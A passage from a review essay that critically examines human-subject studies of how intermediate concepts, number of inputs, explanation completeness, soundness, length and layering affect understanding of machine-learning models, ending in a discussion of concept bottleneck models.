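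Lage and colleagues explain these losses differently in their papers. In the first, they say the rule filtered out the many participants who were "simply breezing through the experiment to get their payment". In the conference paper, they say the material was probably hard for laypeople because it was designed for expert users. The 2018 version somewhat supports the second explanation. It recruited on the same website and also excluded people based on practice questions, but it asked only verification questions and lost just 25% of its participants. If carelessness were the main cause, we wouldn't expect the losses to more than double when the questions became harder.

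So the results describe the minority who could follow nested "and" and "or" conditions after a few minutes of practice. An extra concept could hinder the excluded 59% much more. Names could even have the opposite effect on them, because someone who gets lost in a long condition may benefit more from seeing it broken into steps. The exclusions were reasonable for a study of how experts might use such rules, but they make it risky to apply the figures to the general public.

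### Two versions of the experiment

The 2018 version recruited 600 people and kept 452 of them. It used one to five intermediate concepts. The table compares the times from the two sets of experiments.

| | 2018, recipe | 2018, clinical | 2019, recipe | 2019, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed in the concept experiment | 77 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 62 of 150 | 55 of 150 |
| Each added concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
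| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 s | −11.8 s | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| Each added line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |

The two main findings held in both domains and both years: more concepts took more time, and naming them made people slower. But each extra line added about three times as much time in 2018 as in 2019. At the 2018 rate, three extra lines would take 10 to 11 seconds, which could explain most of that year's slowdown from naming. Narayanan and colleagues thought naming slowed people more than the extra lines alone would, and the 2019 figures support this more clearly than their own do.

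In the 2018 clinical experiment, people were significantly more accurate when there were more concepts (p = 0.00044). Narayanan and colleagues wondered whether new concepts force people to concentrate. But in 2019, the estimated effect was slightly negative and far from significant, so there is little reason to rely on that explanation.

The conference paper gives the same regression results as the first 2019 paper, so it shouldn't count as a third confirmation. It does give model builders more definite advice. Training methods often penalize complexity, and the paper recommends that for decision sets this penalty should target intermediate concepts first and model size second. The support for this order is weaker than it looks, because the 2018 figures alone give no clear reason to cut concepts before lines. Over the ranges tested that year, going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds,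 and going from one concept to five added 18 to 34 seconds.

### Concepts that people can recognise

Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study, *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, as evidence that intermediate concepts can sometimes speed people up if they recognise the concepts. In April 2016, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students short programs about family relations. The students had all taken a course in Prolog, a programming language made up of logical rules. They had to work out what each program did and answer seven questions about it.

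One program defined "great-grandparent". Using only "father" and "mother", it needs eight rules, one for each chain of three parents (such as father of a father of a mother), with 24 conditions in total. If the program first defines "parent" as father or mother, it needs one rule with three conditions, plus two rules with one condition each for the definition, which makes five conditions in total. Defining "parent" therefore removes 19 conditions, far more than naming a concept could remove in the alien rule sets.

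The concept also differed from "windy" in that the program gave it a meaningless name, "p1", but it stood for something every student knew. In the alien example, "windy" was a familiar word with an arbitrary meaning. If familiar meanings are what make a chunk useful, "p1" should have been more helpful than "windy".

Even so, adding "p1" did not help in general. On the great-grandparent program, students who had it scored higher only in the hardest condition, in which meaningless symbols also replaced "father" and "mother" and students were not asked to think of a name for the program before answering. That result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

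The evidence on speed comes from a different comparison, between students who correctly named what a whole program computed and students who did not. Those who named it correctly answered more questions correctly, and Schmid and colleagues report that they were also faster. For "great-grandparent", they averaged 6.76 out of 7, compared with 5.78 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. But a student who is good at Prolog will tend to find the right name and answer quickly, whether or not the name helps. Having some students name the program before answering did not improve scores overall. The study therefore shows that recognition and understanding are correlated, but not that a recognisable intermediate concept saves time. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the same experiment, so it adds no independent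 support.

Expertise may also matter. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well, 13 answered everything correctly, whichever version they had. With so many perfect scores, the study couldn't show whether intermediate concepts help. The exclusions in the alien experiments might similarly have hidden a benefit by removing the people with the most room to improve.

### Scoring the load without participants

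Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, propose to calculate how hard an algorithm is to understand instead of measuring it with people. They represent the algorithm as a graph of operations and adjust the graph to what the reader already knows. An operation that the reader has learned counts as one unit, and any other operation is broken into parts that the reader does know. The load of an operation n is

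CL(n) = C(n) + P(n) + 1,

where C(n) is the number of conditions the reader must keep in mind for it, P(n) is the number of operations that feed into it, and the 1 is for the operation itself. The score for the whole algorithm is the sum of e^CL(n) over all its operations, with e ≈ 2.72.

Their first example is the total revenue from a list of items. Someone who knows only addition and multiplication has to multiply each price by a quantity and then add up the results. The multiplication has a load of 1 and the addition a load of 2, so the score is e + e² ≈ 10.1. Someone who knows the dot product, which combines both steps in a single operation, has a score of e ≈ 2.7. If the total should include only items that cost more than $10, the scores rise to 27.5 and 7.4. A second condition, on the quantity sold, raises them to 74.7 and 20.1. Each condition multiplies both scores by e, so the score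 without the dot product is always 3.7 times as high.

The method makes prior knowledge explicit, which the alien experiments deliberately removed. But it would not have predicted their most surprising result, that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used named concepts. For a reader who doesn't already know "windy", the method breaks the concept back into coughing and checking the news, so the score should be the same for both versions of the rule set. Lalor and Guo count only the load that comes from the material itself, not the load from how it is presented, such as having to search between lines.

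Lalor and Guo see an advantage in their score needing no user studies, which are expensive and don't explain why one algorithm is easier to understand than another. But without such studies, the key assumptions remain untested. They choose the exponential formula because they expect load to grow faster than the number of interacting elements, and they say another nonlinear formula could replace it. In a later example on recommender systems, they use the contents of a high-school equivalency exam and a graduate admissions test to decide what less and more expert readers know.

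The alien experiments could provide a first check of the exponential formula. If each intermediate concept adds one element that the reader has to consider together with all the others, going from three concepts to five should increase the load about seven times as much as going from one to three. If people deal with the concepts one after another, the two increases should be about equal. The published regressions fit a straight line through all three points, so they can't distinguish the two possibilities, but the average times at one, three and five concepts could.

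## Predicting house prices from two or eight inputs

In the scene study, participants had to find the concepts in a photograph, and the interface did the addition. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which participants received every input as a number but had to do the arithmetic themselves. People predicted the model's output best when it had only two inputs and they could see its weights. But they didn't follow that model's advice any more closely, and in three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting a large mistake by the model.

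### The design

In the experiments, 3,800 people in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They also had help from a model that predicted the price using a weighted sum.

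The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden. On the ordinary apartments, both models predicted the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups on these apartments must come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and a fifth group with no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model were shown twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices ten times lower, in case New York prices had confused participants elsewhere in the country.

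### Adding two terms or eight

The two-input model is

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, this gives $700,000 + $1,240,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000. Because all ten ordinary test apartments had one or two bathrooms, a participant could simplify the calculation to $1,000 per square foot, plus $90,000 for one bathroom or $440,000 for two.

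The eight-input model has six more terms. The table works through them for the same apartment, using the weights implied by the published predictions.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input formula | – | – | – | $1,680,000 |
| Bedrooms | 2 | +$90,000 | +$180,000 | $1,860,000 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 | −$25,000 | −$112,500 | $1,747,500 |
| Days on the market | 14 | −$200 | −$2,800 | $1,744,700 |
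| Maintenance fee ($) | 906 | −$110 | −$99,660 | $1,645,040 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.178 | +$100,000 | +$17,800 | $1,662,840 |
| Miles to a school | 0.225 | +$100,000 | +$22,500 | $1,685,340 |

The short formula takes four operations and the long one takes sixteen. The weights stay on the screen but the running total does not, so the participant has to remember a seven-digit number while multiplying 906 by 110. Memory limits matter much more here than for a checklist. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found the same general pattern in a study of 1,000 people, whose accuracy fell as models took more operations to run.

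As expected, people who saw the two-input model's weights came closest to its predictions in both experiments (p < 0.001). People who saw eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights and could rely only on the predictions they had seen during practice. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

The extra terms in the table change the total by only $5,340. On every ordinary apartment, someone with the eight-input model could have ignored six of the weights and still reached the right rounded answer, but this wasn't shown on the screen. The poor results therefore come partly from people not knowing which terms to skip, and a designer could fix that by leaving those terms out.

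A pilot study for a later experiment suggests that people can also learn a two-term formula. Participants who had seen the formula's weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates that were closer to the model's prediction, which they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had memorized the value of a bathroom and of a square foot.

### Following the advice

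On ordinary apartments, participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's predictions, so they would have done better to follow those predictions. Participants with a model still did much better than those without one.

The researchers expected people to stay closer to the predictions of the two-input model with visible weights than to those of the eight-input model with hidden weights. They found no significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.50 and 0.63). They sized the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one. People who saw eight weights deviated most from the predictions and made the largest errors.

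The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who changes their estimate from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the same two groups either (p = 0.21).

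People's stated confidence in the model was a poor indicator of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the two-input model with visible weights 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

People may have had a sensible reason to hold back from trusting the two-input model, since they could see six facts that it ignored. In the version published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare this to the "broken leg problem": a model may predict cinema visits very well, but we should overrule it if we know that the person has just broken a leg. They suggest that people might have trusted the two-input model more if they had known that the other six facts would not improve it.

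### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two test apartments were chosen to make the model predict badly. Both models added a large amount for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the two-input formula gives $1,516,000. With one bathroom it would give $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms account for almost half the predicted price.

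People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not (p = 0.003 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). The effect was fairly small. The published variance figures imply that seeing the weights kept people about $37,000 closer to the inflated price in the first experiment, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the second, the difference was about $7,000 on a predicted price of roughly $150,000, or a third of a standard deviation.

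The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the models predicted $1.1 to $1.2 million. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that, in the first experiment, visible weights made estimates much less accurate (p < 0.001) but did not significantly change how far they were from the prediction (p = 0.24). These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price and the prediction gets closer to the prediction as it gets further from the sale price.

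### Did the weights overload people?

In the third experiment, visible weights did not affect how well people corrected either mistake. The researchers proposed two reasons for the change. The first is information overload. A screen full of numbers may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd, but in the third experiment people had already studied each apartment before the model appeared. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could work out the model's inflated price had a high number in front of them, while people with hidden weights had usually guessed lower.

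The fourth experiment tested the overload account on 800 new participants, all with the two-input model. It dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. For two odd apartments, half the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. One was the apartment from before, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

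Without the message, people who saw the weights corrected both predictions less, as before (p < 0.001), so anchoring on their own guess cannot fully explain this. With the message, the difference was no longer significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and 0.10), but a rough calculation from the test statistics suggests that about half the original difference remained for the smaller apartment.

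Overload is probably the wrong name for the problem, because the display in this experiment had just two weights and a constant, and people had found it the easiest to use when predicting the model's output. The stated value of $350,000 per bathroom may have given people a reason to accept the high price, or it may have drawn their attention to the bathrooms and away from the single bedroom that showed something was wrong. The red message would help in any of these cases, because it directs people to exactly what they should look at.

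The experiment also can't show whether more weights make a mistake harder to notice, because the researchers left out the eight-input model. They did so because the number of inputs had not seemed to strongly affect how well people corrected mistakes, though their tables for the third experiment show a significant effect for the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.001).

The researchers suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, having users make their own estimate first, and warning them automatically about unusual cases. The red message is some evidence that warnings help, but the researchers wrote it knowing which apartments were unusual, and a real system would have to detect them.

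### From floor area to concepts

Participants are given floor area as a number, so they do not have to recognise it. These experiments therefore isolate the difficulty of combining terms from the errors in concept recall that affected the scene study.

A formula made of concepts should take less of that effort, because the reader doesn't have to multiply anything and can ignore absent concepts. The effort depends on how many concepts are present, though a reader comparing four scenes has to calculate a separate sum for each unless the interface does it.

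The experiments do not establish a maximum number of inputs, because they tested nothing between two and eight. The eight-input model also had less intuitive weights. It lowered the price for each additional room and raised it for each mile from the subway, the opposite of what most buyers would expect. These weights may have caused some of the trouble people had with eight inputs.

### Charts in place of weights

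A designer can also spare readers the multiplication by drawing a chart for each input, with a curve that shows how much each value adds to the prediction. A model that adds up such curves is a generalized additive model. It is often more accurate than a weighted sum, but twelve inputs can mean twelve charts. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, describe a method that smooths some curves, replaces others with single weights and drops the rest. They estimate the load of the resulting display as

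load ∝ C + αL + βW,

where C is the number of visual chunks in the curves, L is the number of straight-line charts, and W is the number of weights drawn as bars. A visual chunk is a stretch of curve between two turning points, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks.

To set α and β, the researchers timed 305 people as they memorized displays with 4, 8 or 12 inputs. Each straight-line chart added about 7% to the reading time, each bar 5% and each chunk of curve 4%. Compared with a chunk of curve, a straight-line chart therefore has a weight (α) of about 1.8 and a bar (β) about 1.2. The paper gives β as 0.686, which seems to compare a bar with a straight-line chart instead.

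The reading times are weak evidence for counting chunks. Displays with more curves nearly always had more chunks, so the study could hardly separate their effects. When the regression included both, additional chunks were associated with shorter reading times.

In computer tests on four datasets, some of the simplified displays were as accurate as the full set of curves, with about as little load as a short list of weights. On other data, a lower load meant lower accuracy. Abdul and colleagues then compared three displays of a model of Boston house prices. They report 398 participants, although their three groups add up to 381. Only about one in five people who attempted the study passed its chart-reading test.

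People read the weights and the mixed display faster than the full curves (p = 0.004) and redrew them more accurately from memory (p < 0.0001). But when they had the display in front of them and had to work out how a change in one input would affect the price, they made the smallest errors with the full curves, larger errors with the mixed display, and the largest with the weights. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math". With a curve, people can read off two heights and subtract.

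Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, questioned whether chunks are the best thing to count. They had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading single curves, drawn from a set of 144 with the labels removed, on a nine-point scale. They checked which visual property best predicted each curve's average rating. The number of kinks (peaks and valleys) explained 73.2% of the variance, compared with 69.1% for chunks. After a logarithmic transformation, the figures were 86.4% and 85.7%.

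The margin is very small, and it is odd that the two measures differ at all. If kinks are turning points and chunks are the stretches between them, there should always be one more chunk than there are kinks. The difference probably comes from how the software detects them.

The shape of the relationship is more informative. Kruschel and colleagues propose the formula

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks).

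Adding one kink to a curve that has none raises the predicted difficulty rating by 0.95 points, but going from 11 kinks to 12 raises it by only 0.11. A count of chunks would treat the two changes as equal. Some of this flattening may come from the rating scale, which stops at nine. The ratings also measure how hard the curves felt to read, not whether people used them correctly. But if the pattern holds, smoothing a very jagged curve slightly will barely help the reader, while removing the only kink in a simple curve will make a noticeable difference.

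## Complete and simplified explanations of a music recommender

Dropping inputs or smoothing curves makes a display easier to read, but it also makes the display incomplete or slightly inaccurate. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined these two losses separately by giving 17 people explanations of a music recommender. The people who received the longest and most accurate explanations tended to understand the recommender best.

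The researchers call an explanation complete to the extent that it covers the whole system, and sound to the extent that each part of it is true. Suppose a program chose a song because 15 similar listeners liked the artist. An explanation that mentions only five of those listeners is true but incomplete. If the program also used a hundred rules, an explanation that replaces them with a single simpler rule is unsound.

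### One song, four explanations

Each participant named five artists. The program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes best matched the participant's, and picked 20 more artists that those users played. It took the 25 most popular songs by each of these 20 artists and predicted which of the 500 songs the participant would like. To make each prediction, it combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of checks on features such as loudness and tempo. The eight songs with the most confident predictions became the playlist.

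One published example is "Breed" by Nirvana, which 93 of the 100 trees voted for. The table shows how the four groups' explanations would differ for this song.

| | Complete and sound | Complete but simplified | Sound but partial | Middling on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this song | four of the 100 trees | a check on one feature, such as danceability | four of the 100 trees | one tree that imitates the 100 |
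| Why this artist | 15 similar listeners | 15 similar listeners | 5 similar listeners | 10 similar listeners |
| Chart of the program's confidence | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Flow chart of the whole process | yes | yes | no | no |
| Participants | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Everyone also received a full list of the song features the program could use. All the explanations were on paper, and none of the participants had a background in computer science.

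In practice, it can be hard to reduce one property without reducing the other. For example, refitting the golf-course formula with fewer terms leaves out some concepts and also changes the weights of the rest.

### What the participants understood

After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had recommended it, and at the end participants completed a questionnaire. The mental model score, which measured how well someone understood the program, was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4.

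Three of the four highest scores came from the group given complete and sound explanations, and most of the group given middling ones scored near the bottom. The complete but simplified group had the second-highest average, and the sound but partial group was among the worst. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the complete and sound explanations to overload people and the middling ones to work best.

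People with complete explanations also made fewer mistakes about song features, though they still made many. They averaged 5.5 correct mentions and 4.6 incorrect ones, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else. Every participant thought at least once that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had the full list of features.

The effect of soundness is less clear. Kulesza and colleagues report that fewer people understood how the program chose artists when the explanations were more sound. They suggest that the complicated song sheets distracted people from the flow chart. People with sound explanations looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people with simplified ones. However, only half the people with sound explanations had a flow chart. If the average includes the people without one,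 those who had one looked at it about 1.6 times each, more than the simplified group did.

It is fairer to compare the two complete groups, whose explanations differed only in the song sheet. The simplified group better understood how the program chose artists, but the sound group scored higher overall, and only its members correctly described how the program chose songs.

### Effort and trust

To estimate whether the explanations seemed worth the effort, the researchers added up ratings of how useful the time had been and subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The group given complete but simplified explanations scored highest, at more than three times the score of either group with less complete explanations. The complete and sound group also scored higher than those two. So people didn't seem to resent the extra material, though they had volunteered for a session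 of up to two hours and may have been more patient than most users of a music service.

The group given complete but simplified explanations trusted them least, and its members gave the three lowest trust scores in the study. One member couldn't understand why the sheets kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else.

This group rated its explanations as both inaccurate and incomplete, although they covered as much of the process as any other group's. Across all participants, accuracy and completeness ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People could apparently tell that something was wrong, but not whether information was missing or false. A designer who relies on such ratings won't know whether to add information or correct it.

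### What 17 people can show

Kulesza and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and report no significance tests. If the explanations made no difference, a particular group of four participants would take at least three of the top four places about 2% of the time, and at least one of the four groups would do so about 12% of the time. The 12% figure is more relevant because the researchers had expected a different group to do best, so the ranking is suggestive at most.

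The scoring also favoured some groups. People with the flow chart had read how the program chose artists, so they could earn points by repeating it. The middling group's song sheet showed a single decision tree, but the researchers counted it as an error to say that the program followed a single path through a tree, so participants who believed their sheet could lose points. This is a real drawback of unsound explanations, but it makes the group's low scores poor evidence about the harm of leaving information out.

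Also, no group saw explanations that were both very incomplete and very simplified. The paper criticizes commercial services for explaining a recommendation in one sentence, which is roughly what such a group would have seen.

A study like this is better at showing how misunderstandings happen. One participant asked whether the program took lyrics into account, reread the list of features and concluded that it probably did not. The study also shows that some people without technical training can cope with a very full explanation, but it can't establish how many would, or how much each additional piece of information adds to understanding.

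### Do omissions do more harm than length?

The study gives a reason not to keep explanations short at all costs. If an explanation of why a song was recommended leaves out a step, people may fill the gap with a guess. A longer explanation takes more time to read, but it doesn't create false beliefs in the same way. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) describes the same tendency to infer things that an explanation does not contain, and proposes adding a second explanation that addresses the most likely wrong inferences.

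Cognitive load theory instead suggests that extra material can hinder understanding, as the eight weights did in the house-price experiments.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The six extra weights made the sum much longer but barely changed the answer. The flow chart gave people new information and showed how the other sheets fitted together, and they could read the sheets one at a time. Length alone probably matters less than what the extra material adds and how much of it people must combine at once. Participants in the music study never had to predict a recommendation, so the study can't show whether the longer explanations would have helped with that.

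*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both description and prediction. Its 124 participants watched a program play a simple strategy game and predicted its next target 14 times. After each prediction, one group saw maps of what had influenced the program's choice, another saw bars showing its estimates of the points it would win or lose, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

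At the end, people who had seen both explanations described the program's reasoning significantly better than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). But at three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

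The evidence on predictions is weak, because this pattern would appear at three or more points about one time in ten even if all four groups were equally good. The evidence on time is clearer. At every point, the extra time people took with both explanations was more than the extra time for the maps plus the extra time for the bars. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Combining the two explanations seems to have taken work beyond reading each of them, as cognitive load theory predicts for elements that interact.

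### Later tests of soundness and length

If users find full explanations too much effort, Kulesza and colleagues recommend giving up some soundness and keeping completeness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay highlighted this stretch, because random peaks and valleys elsewhere made it hard to find. For some groups, the researchers shifted the overlay so that it covered only part of the stretch.

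After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| People who named the right pattern | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. At 85%, the difference from 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 15 points worse to 2 points better. Even with a perfect overlay, many people did little better than chance, so a sound explanation alone wasn't enough for accurate predictions.

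However, a shifted overlay points people to a place that played no part in the decision, while a simplified rule about danceability refers to something the program used. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against misleading explanations than against simple ones.

An explanation can also become more complete without getting much longer. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the prediction. Some participants saw a single alternative value, and others saw a range of values. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved understanding of the model, but this doesn't show that ranges work better than single values.

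Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied explanation length more directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 people to judge 15 language-model answers to reasoning questions, each with an explanation. When the answer was wrong, people recognised this an estimated 25% of the time with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones.

The study sorted existing answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length instead of comparing short, medium and long explanations for the same question, so the result is limited evidence for a middle length. Only seven answers were wrong, so each group had just a few, and the errors in the medium group may simply have been easier to spot. The task also measured whether people could find a mistake in an answer, not whether they understood how the model worked.

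### Short first, detail on request

Designers often try to avoid choosing between short and complete explanations by using layers, also called progressive disclosure, where the user first sees a short version and can open more detail. Springer and Whittaker (2018) recommend this in *Progressive Disclosure*, based on two studies of a program that estimated the mood of people's writing. In the first, 100 people tried a version that showed only an overall score and another that also coloured each word by its estimated mood. They expected the more detailed version to perform better but changed their minds after using it, and their comments suggest that the colours were distracting. This is a reason to start with a simple explanation, but neither study tested a layered one.

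*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports a controlled test in which 32 participants assessed AI systems using either summary or detailed explanations of their training data, with and without layers. Participants preferred the detailed explanations and felt they understood more with them, but found them more demanding. Layers did not effectively reduce this load, though they made people feel they had learned more. A related position paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), adds that the load was moderate even for detailed explanations, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there may have been little for layers to reduce.

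It remains unclear whether layers improve actual understanding. Anik and Bunt tried to measure understanding by asking participants to list each system's strengths and weaknesses, then checking whether the lists were accurate. They consider this measure limited because people can draw different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also warn that detailed explanations may make people overestimate how much they understand.

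Layered explanations also work only if readers open the right layer. In the music study, about half the people who referred to the flow chart correctly described how the program made recommendations, a larger share than for any other sheet. Yet participants rarely referred to it and kept returning to the sheets about individual songs. Kulesza and colleagues suggest making abstract explanations like the flow chart available on request, but people who ignored it on paper may be even less likely to click a button to see it.

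## Shortening the concept list in concept bottleneck models

The designer of a concept bottleneck model can shorten the list of concepts inside the model, so that a concept missing from the explanation also plays no part in the prediction. Layered explanations, by contrast, hide detail that the model still uses. Shortening the list lowers accuracy. Recent image classifiers limited to about 30 concepts per class were roughly 1 to 8 percentage points less accurate than a standard model without a limit. A short list also makes it harder for a model to reach high accuracy with concepts that don't mean what their names suggest, but some models with short lists still do.

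### Few concepts per class, or few per image

A bottleneck model usually scores each class with a weighted sum of concepts, like the golf-course formula, and designers shorten it in the same way, by penalising the weights during training. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, choose the weights w that minimise

prediction error + λ × [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) ½ Σw²].

A larger λ gives a shorter list. The first term in the brackets produces weights of exactly zero. Shrinking a weight from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces this term as much as shrinking it from 2.1 to 2.0, so training removes any weight that improves the predictions too little to offset its penalty. Equal reductions in a weight lower the squared term less and less as the weight approaches zero, so the squared term alone would leave many tiny weights in place.

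The alternative is a gate, a number that multiplies a concept's contribution and is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The model calculates the gates separately for each image, so "road" might count for one photograph of a golf course but not another. *Clarity* compares three ways to train gates to stay mostly off. The first penalises the sum of the gate values, the second penalises the expected number of gates that are on, and the third penalises departures from a starting assumption that each gate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on.

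A penalty on the weights gives each class a short list of concepts that applies to every image. If "golf course" keeps a negative weight for "road", that term stays in the sum even when the photograph has no road. Srivastava and colleagues standardise the concept scores, so an unusually low score for "road" raises the score for "golf course". A gate can remove the term from that photograph's sum. The reader then has less to check, but can't tell whether the gate removed "road" because there is no road or because the concept wasn't useful. To learn how the model recognises golf courses in general, the reader would have to look at the lists for many photographs.

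### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) to compare models whose lists differ in length. For m concepts and n classes, with W_ij as the weight of concept i for class j,

NEC = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{W_ij ≠ 0},

where the term after the sums is 1 if the weight is not zero and 0 if it is. The table shows an invented model with six concepts and three classes.

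| | Grass | Sky | Building | Road | Bed | Sofa | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf course | 2.6 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Street | −1.9 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.8 | 2 |

The NEC is (4 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 3, half the size of the vocabulary. Because it is an average, it doesn't show that one class uses twice as many concepts as another. It also counts a weight of 0.01 the same as a weight of 3.

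With an NEC of 30, comparing two classes could take up to 60 concepts, almost twice the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed.

### How much do the concepts account for?

A short list is useful only if it still contains most of what the model needs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score:

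completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance).

Suppose a model sorts photographs into four scenes with 85% accuracy, where chance is 25%. If the concept scores alone allow 70% accuracy, completeness is (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.75. Completeness here means how much information the concept scores contain, whether or not a person could use it, whereas in the music study it meant how much of the recommender's process an explanation covered.

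In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the answer, so leaving out a single concept lowers completeness from 1 to 0. The value of a concept can therefore depend on which others are on the list. Omitting a concept does less damage in bottleneck models that add up weighted scores, because it removes only that concept's term.

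The score has two weaknesses. It measures accuracy against the correct labels, so a set of concepts could score 1 even if the predictions based on it were wrong on different images from those the model gets wrong. Yeh and colleagues also estimate the accuracy available from the concepts by training an extra network that turns concept scores back into the model's internal representation. The reader never sees this network, which can account for most of the accuracy.

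*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* tested this by replacing the concepts with random ones. The random concepts still reproduced the model's top label for 97.6% of images with an extra network of about a million adjustable numbers, but for only 1.3% with a plain weighted sum, which a reader could in principle follow. A high completeness score is therefore weak evidence that the displayed concepts explain the model's predictions.

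### What short lists cost in accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues tested very short concept lists, with an NEC of 5. Across five image collections, their model was 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods. Averaged over several list lengths, its advantage was 0.45 to 29.78 points, so the choice of method seems to matter most when the list is very short. These figures compare methods with each other and do not measure how much accuracy a model loses when its list is limited.

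*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with a standard model that has no limit. The comparison uses two image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The table gives the percentage of images each model labelled correctly.

| Image collection | Classes | ResNet50, no limit | ResNet50, NEC about 30 | ViT-L/14, no limit | ViT-L/14, NEC about 30 |
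|---|---|---|---|---|---|
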